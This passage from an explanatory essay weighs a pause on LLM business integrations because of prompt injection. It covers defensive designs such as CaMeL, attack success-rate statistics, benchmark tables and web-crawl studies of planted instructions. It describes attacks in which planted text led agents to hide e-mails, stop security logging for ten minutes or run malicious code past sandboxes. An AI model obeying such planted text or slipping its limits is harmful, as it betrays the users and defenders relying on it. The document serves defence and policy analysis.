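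Meta suggests having each tool declare which of the three properties it gives an agent. Software could then count the properties and block an action or ask for approval when a new connection would give an agent all three. This would help administrators who, like many of ServiceNow's customers, do not realise how their agents combine. The scheme would still rely on each tool's maker to recognise that, for example, displaying an image can send data out.

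Willison hopes for a version of CaMeL with well-chosen default policies and a clear interface. Vendors are better placed than customers to provide both, because they know what their tools can do and can test one set of defaults for many companies.

### Use in products by late 2026

Several vendors had adopted parts of these proposals by late 2026. Lockdown Mode removes most of ChatGPT's ways to communicate externally, which leaves it close to Meta's combination of properties A and B. Salesforce requires confirmation by default before its agents send e-mail, which is the supervision Meta recommends when an agent has all three properties. Before OpenAI discontinued the Atlas browser, its logged-out mode kept the agent out of the user's accounts. These measures restrict what an agent can reach or do, but they still allow the LLM that chooses the actions to read text from outsiders.

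It is less clear whether any major business product has gone as far as CaMeL. The test results above come from research software, and Meta's example agents are hypothetical. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, advises keeping an agent's tasks within permitted bounds. That supports the general approach but does not show that OpenAI built its own products this way. Outsiders also cannot rule out that a vendor has adopted such a design, because the inner workings of commercial assistants are mostly not public.

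A buyer can ask the vendor whether the LLM that chooses the next action ever reads text from outsiders. If it does, the buyer should ask which actions that text could trigger and what code would stop them.

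## The arguments for and against a pause

Official guidance mostly lets a company use an LLM integration if it accepts the risk. The arguments for a pause depend on who would have to stop.

A halt by vendors would keep new integrations off the market. Greshake wanted something close to this in 2023, to last until robust mitigations existed. A vendor that halts alone may lose customers to one that carries on, so most of the large competitors would probably have to take part.

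Buyers can refuse a product without waiting for anyone else, and Gartner advised them to block AI browsers. Each company can weigh a product against its own needs, but refusing it protects only the data that company controls. Its accountants, for example, may still load its contracts into their own AI assistant.

A legal limit would also bind companies that disagree with it. Neither Greshake nor Gartner asked for one. Lawmakers would have to define the forbidden integrations, which is difficult. Gartner's definition of an AI browser, for example, seemed to cover the browser that comes with Windows.

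Some of the best-known critics would rule out only certain uses of LLMs. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, May 2024), Schneier suggests that a traffic camera might do better with a narrow program that reads licence plates than with a general LLM, which someone could mislead by holding up a sign. He asks engineers to think carefully before using LLMs where people may attack them. Willison distrusts browser agents in general, but he welcomed Lockdown Mode and CaMeL, which both keep an assistant in use with tighter limits.

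### The case for waiting, in five premises

The people who urge caution give different reasons for it. Together, their reasons make the following argument.

1. Nobody knows how to reliably stop an LLM from following planted text.
2. An injection can do more damage the more access a product gives the LLM.
3. Competition rewards vendors for releasing integrations early.
4. When an attack succeeds, the losses fall mostly on customers.
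5. Making a technology safe costs more once companies depend on it.

Therefore, companies should hold back on LLM integrations until they understand the problem better.

Prompt injection has no fix and the damage it causes is growing, which are reasons to worry about adding more integrations. Vendors compete with each other and their customers bear the losses, which would explain why vendors don't wait voluntarily. Repairs also get more expensive over time, which is the reason to act now. If they didn't, a company could connect its data today and secure the product later at no extra expense.

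Schneier explains why prompt injection has no fix yet by comparing LLMs to the old phone network. In the 1960s, people could make free calls from AT&T pay phones by playing a 2,600 Hz tone, which a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce. This worked because the network sent its commands along the same line as callers' voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not end the fraud until a new system in the 1980s carried the commands on a separate channel. LLMs have the same weakness because they receive commands and data together, and Schneier expects that a researcher will find a way to separate them "someday".

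Vendors have a commercial reason to announce a fix for prompt injection, but they don't claim to have one. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". This is good evidence that there is no fix yet for the LLM itself. Designs that limit what an injected LLM can do could still make a product safe enough for some tasks. But an SC Media article from the security company Sophos reports that no mainstream coding agent, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted the dual LLM pattern or CaMeL, which are two such designs.

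An LLM with more access can do more damage almost by definition, and incident records support the link. In August 2026, OWASP published a new list of the ten main risks of LLM applications. "Excessive agency", meaning that an LLM has more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the practitioners' votes and the incident data agreed most clearly on this change.

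The evidence that competition speeds up releases is only circumstantial. OpenAI released its Atlas browser while calling prompt injection unsolved. Competitive pressure could explain this, but OpenAI may also have judged the product good enough. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite its competitors. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the AI testing company Gray Swan, hopes that public comparisons will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. That could happen if buyers looked at the comparisons before choosing a product. Whether competition currently speeds up releases more than it improves them is a matter of judgement.

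Customers plausibly bear most of the losses, because the stolen records are theirs and the vendor mainly pays for a repair. Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point told Clubic about a transport company whose chatbot gave a customer false information about a refund. The customer sued and won. No attacker was involved, but the case shows that a business can be liable for what its LLM tells people. A contract could move some of the loss to the vendor, but it could not easily compensate the people whose details are in a stolen mailbox, who never chose the product. Their position supports a legal limit more than it supports leaving the decision to buyers.

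### What the history of SQL injection supports

David C uses the history of SQL injection to warn about embedding LLMs in most applications. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s. The attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had defenses against injection. After a decade of break-ins and data leaks, developers had better default settings and methods, and SQL injection is now rare in websites. He fears "a similar wave of breaches" if companies don't design their LLM applications with prompt injection in mind.

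This history shows that a weakness can spread for more than ten years after people have described it, and that the worst period can come when the technology is already widely used. Late repairs must have been expensive for many site owners, who had to find every place in their old code that pasted a visitor's input into a command. But David C gives no costs for early or late repairs, so the history doesn't directly show that late ones cost more.

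Site owners could fix SQL injection one command at a time by using parameterised queries. If web developers had paused in the late 1990s, they would have known what to do before starting again. Developers who paused over prompt injection would have no equivalent fix to apply, so the pause could last indefinitely.

The lack of a fix for prompt injection can also be an argument for waiting. When developers find a way to reliably separate instructions from data, it may require a new kind of model, much as the phone network needed new switches. Companies that had built their work on today's assistants would then have more to replace than those that waited.

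Vendors run most business assistants on their own servers, so they can fix flaws centrally. Microsoft repaired six flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot without any action by customers, which nobody could have done for thousands of separate websites. Removing a function is harder. Salesforce's limit on web addresses could disrupt agents that customers had already built, so each company that built on Agentforce made the change harder.

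The fifth premise therefore holds for restrictions, but much less for patches. It supports setting strict limits before a product launches, as David C also recommends. It supports delaying the launch only where the vendor can't yet provide those limits.

### How a 1% success rate becomes 63%

A vendor might answer that its model almost never follows a planted instruction, but in Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack*, Willison calls filtering out 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in security.

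The earlier calculation for a filter that stops 95% of attacks works for any success rate *p*. If *n* attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others, at least one succeeds with probability:

`P = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. A 1% rate is realistic, since Anthropic measured that rate against an attacker who adapted and combined several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes the figure as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem."

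Real attempts aren't fully independent, and measurements of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show how much this can matter. In a Gray Swan benchmark, very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With independent attempts at 4.7% each, the formula would give about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. (The second 63% is a coincidence.)

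One likely reason is that some products are much easier to attack than others. If an attack works 10% of the time against one product in ten and never against the rest, the average success rate is still 1%. But an attacker who picks a product at random and tries 100 times has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Customers of the vulnerable product will almost certainly be compromised if the attacker tries it 100 times.

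The formula can also understate the danger, because it assumes that attempts are independent, while attackers can learn from failed ones. A defender who watches the logs may learn from those attempts too.

The average number of successes doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent. A hundred attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, will produce one success on average, even if the successes are concentrated in a few products. That average is more useful for assessing the threat from a criminal who writes to thousands of companies and doesn't care which of them he robs. Independence matters more to a single company estimating its own risk.

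### How well the models of 2026 resist

Prompt injection attacks now succeed less often, at least against the best models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5's resistance to them for its system card, the safety report published with the model in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results of a Gray Swan benchmark, in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

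The card also reports that no attack worked on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks and each counted once, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers don't choose at random, so a skilled one could succeed more often. The test also used Anthropic's own software, and a company that connects the same model to its own tools may get a different result.

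In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks. The company says it funds the tracker itself and controls the findings. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* explains that the tracker gives the probability that at least one of 15 different attacks will work. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the result for Kimi, a Chinese model. Check Point's subsidiary Lakera has its own index, which tests 128 models with about 3,000 malicious requests each.

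| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Gray Swan benchmark, in the system card | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Same | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Same | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser test, in Anthropic's own software | None in 129 scenarios |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Gray Swan's tracker | 2.3% within 15 |
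| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Same | 2.5% within 15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Same | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Same | 94.3% within 15 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI), the best of 128 models | Lakera's index | 8.3% of requests |

Readers can compare these figures within a test but not between tests. Lakera's index, for instance, includes both attacks by third parties and requests that make a model reveal its own instructions. Test conditions also affect the results. Very strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt in the benchmark described above, but only 0.5% of attempts succeeded in a public competition that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI companies.

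*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack normally succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

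The rules also helped the attackers, who could see the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so the participants as a group didn't run out of attacks that worked.

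Prompt injection now succeeds less often against the best models, which weakens the case for pausing products that use those models and give them little access. But not every model a vendor might choose has improved as much. Companies often host open models themselves, and attacks on some of those models succeed in most cases after 15 attempts.

Developers also disagree about what to publish. VentureBeat compared their safety documents from the spring of 2026. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and reported results after repeated attempts for some of these tests. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks on connected services, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Attacks on the Opus 4.8 browser agent succeeded about 31% of the time without safeguards, but this makes Anthropic look worse than Google only because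 Anthropic reported more.

A good score can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained partly because its latest models had already "saturated" the common robustness tests. Training on more attacks doesn't always help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

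### Injections on public web pages

Although prompt injection is hard to stop, two large searches of the public web found little serious crime that used it. These searches are the best evidence on how often criminals use the technique.

Google published its search in April 2026, using Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion web pages in each monthly edition. Google first looked for typical phrases that address an AI or tell it to ignore its instructions. Most of the matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to sort them and then had people check the results.

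Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as an invisible request to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. Others tried to keep AI agents away, including one who sent them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data, and several that would try to delete the files on a user's computer, though it thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be experimenting, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

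Google reports that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no absolute number, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or thousands. It expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and criminals can use AI to do some of the work.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The site's operator had placed the injection in about 81% of cases, and visitors' comments accounted for less than 2%. With results from two other search services, the researchers collected about 15,400 injections, 95% of which followed 54 recurring templates. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's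 content, 3,000 to detect AI bots, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such injections work, by having 13 models summarise pages that contained them. When the models received a page as plain text, they followed the planted instruction in up to 8% of trials, and smaller models did worst. The rate was 0.2 to 1.1% when the page kept its structure, such as the markup that identifies hidden comments. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by keeping that structure.

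Both searches have the same gaps. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and contains no private e-mail, support tickets or shared company files, which is where most attacks on business software would arrive. Both searches also began with known phrases, so they could miss an e-mail like the one in EchoLeak, which got past Microsoft's classifier by reading like an ordinary request to a colleague. The searches are good evidence that crude injections are rare and mostly harmless on public pages, but very little evidence about whether anyone is sending careful ones to company mailboxes.

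### Criminal use and the missing losses

Evidence that criminals use prompt injection exists but is thin. Merveille told Clubic about a company that used AI agents to search its security logs for signs of an attack. The attackers put an instruction into a free-text field of their web requests, which the logs recorded. An agent read it and stopped recording their activity for ten minutes, and a later message told it to resume. Merveille names neither the company nor the damage, and Check Point sells protection against such attacks. Some of these caveats also apply to the malicious instruction file that Forever Security found in a customer's Downloads folder. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools for such attacks on AI agents.

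OWASP's June 2026 report on AI agents links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of risk for agents, and it cites real incidents and CVEs where the previous year's edition mostly described plausible threats. This evidence is weaker than it first seems, because two of the attacks, including the largest incident in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, did not require an LLM to follow planted text. In the largest, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a component of many agent frameworks, was available for three hours in March 2026, and users downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. According to the article, the attacker was an autonomous bot that got in through badly configured automation and a stolen publishing token. In the other, the maker of a tool for agents added a line of code that stole data.

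The six categories therefore describe where prompt injection could contribute to harm, not how much harm it has done. Two of the CVEs in the report also show ordinary controls failing. In Cursor, an attacker could tamper with the agent's environment so that commands on the approved list ran malicious code, which was easier because those commands were approved automatically. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent's own output could move the boundary of its sandbox.

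OWASP's August list ranks prompt injection first for the third year in a row, although it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and incidents for one quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP explains that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

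OWASP may be right that incidents are few because defences are working. But if it also treats many incidents as proof of a large risk, no incident count could ever lower the risk's ranking. OWASP could test its explanation by comparing incident rates at companies that spend a lot on defence with those at companies that spend little.

A simpler reason to distrust the low count is that a vulnerability database records flaws in products, not thefts from customers. It also misses flaws that have no CVE, as was the case for Salesforce's PipeLeak when researchers first disclosed it. Victims of an attack like EchoLeak would also have little to report. New EU reporting rules should at least alert the authorities if prompt injection starts to cause large losses in Europe. One set of rules requires banks and other financial companies to report a major incident within four hours, and another law requires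 an early warning within 24 hours.

Opponents of a pause are correct, for now, that there are few confirmed large losses. In an SC Media article, Sophos calls the threat "still mostly theory" and notes that there has been no widely understood catastrophe at a large company. Sophos treats this as a warning period in which companies can prepare. Opponents can just as reasonably argue that three years of growing use without a known disaster should lower estimates of the danger. The evidence doesn't settle this, because nobody knows how many thefts went unnoticed.

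### Benefits, and use without permission

A pause would also have drawbacks. A survey by Singla and colleagues (2025), cited by Dziemian and colleagues, found that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function and 62% were experimenting with agents. These figures show that companies want the products but don't measure how much they gain from them. So many companies probably get something out of summarised mail or faster programming. Even Schneier calls handling e-mail "a perfectly reasonable application for an LLM" in the essay that explains why it is insecure.

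The benefits often depend on the same access that creates the risk. According to the Sophos article, companies have seen trial projects fail because the limits on an agent made it useless, and the abilities people want most are reading their data, understanding outside material and acting on it. A pause only on agents that combine all three abilities would spare simpler integrations, such as an assistant that answers questions from a fixed manual, but it would remove much of what customers are paying for. Whether the benefits outweigh the expected losses depends on the task, and no one has measured both for a typical company.

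Employees may also use AI tools that their employer has not approved, which security people call "shadow AI". OWASP's contributors found it in almost every organisation they examined for the June report. According to IBM data cited there, only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting it. If a company blocks an official assistant, employees may move its files to private accounts, where the company has no logs and no control over settings.

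The objection that employees will secretly use blocked tools works against refusals by buyers, particularly when a company offers no replacement. It is weaker against a halt by vendors, since employees can't secretly use a product that nobody sells, although they could still install an open-source agent such as OpenClaw. It also suggests giving staff an approved assistant with fewer abilities instead of banning assistants outright.

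### Learning from use

Opponents of a pause also argue that vendors can learn to defend a product only once people attack it. Gavish writes that the spread of agents and the variety of content they handle keep producing new kinds of attack. By this reasoning, a vendor that delayed its launch would know no more about how to defend its product when it did launch.

Some of this learning does not require customers. Participants in Gray Swan's competition attacked simulated mailboxes, code projects and web pages, and the organisers shared the successful attacks with the model makers and the British and American AI institutes. OpenAI built its automated attacker to find weaknesses before a model's wider release. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week contest, sponsored by Reflection and other AI companies, in which the public attacks production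 agent harnesses, the finished software around the models.

Simulations do miss vulnerabilities. EchoLeak depended on a Teams service that fetched outside addresses, and nobody would have thought to include that service in a general test. Researchers found the flaw because they could use the real Copilot, which Greshake and colleagues could not do in 2023. So outside researchers need the actual product, but not other people's confidential mail. A vendor could give them a working version with invented data for some months before launch.

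The argument that vendors learn from deployment is a good objection to stopping all development but a weak one to delaying a general release. During a delay, vendors would still not learn how real criminals behave, since criminals have no reason to show their methods in a contest.

### What would end a pause

Supporters of a pause want it to last until the problem is better understood, but they have not agreed on how to test for that. The conditions that Greshake and Gartner gave were too vague to use as a test. A pause with no condition for ending it is hard to distinguish from a ban, and vendors would have little reason to accept it.

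Common tests are becoming available. In the spring of 2026, buyers had to compare safety documents that measured different things. By December, Gray Swan's tracker applied one measure to models from several companies. Nick Winter of Gray Swan told Fakti.bg that the field needs evidence that people can verify and challenge. But someone would still have to decide whether, for example, a 2.3% chance of compromise within 15 attacks is acceptable for a payroll system.

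A fixed score would also be a poor condition for lifting a pause. Developers would train their models for the test, and attackers would move on to methods it doesn't include. Dziemian and colleagues expect fixed security tests to become obsolete quickly, so Gray Swan repeats its competition with new scenarios. The choice of test matters too. PromptArmor built one around long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. These include Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark had broken. Gray Swan's tracker has since recorded successes against that model as well. PromptArmor sells security services, but its results are a reason not to lift a pause because of one good score.

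Supporters of a pause could propose that it end for each product once that product meets a set condition. OWASP's August list, as quoted by Invicti, advises developers to build systems so that "nothing important breaks" when an attacker fools the model. An outside tester could check a vendor's evidence for this without knowing why or how often LLMs follow planted text. Some integrations could pass such a check today, so the pause would end at different times for different products. An agent that reads strangers' e-mail, searches confidential files and sends messages without approval would probably have to wait much longer.
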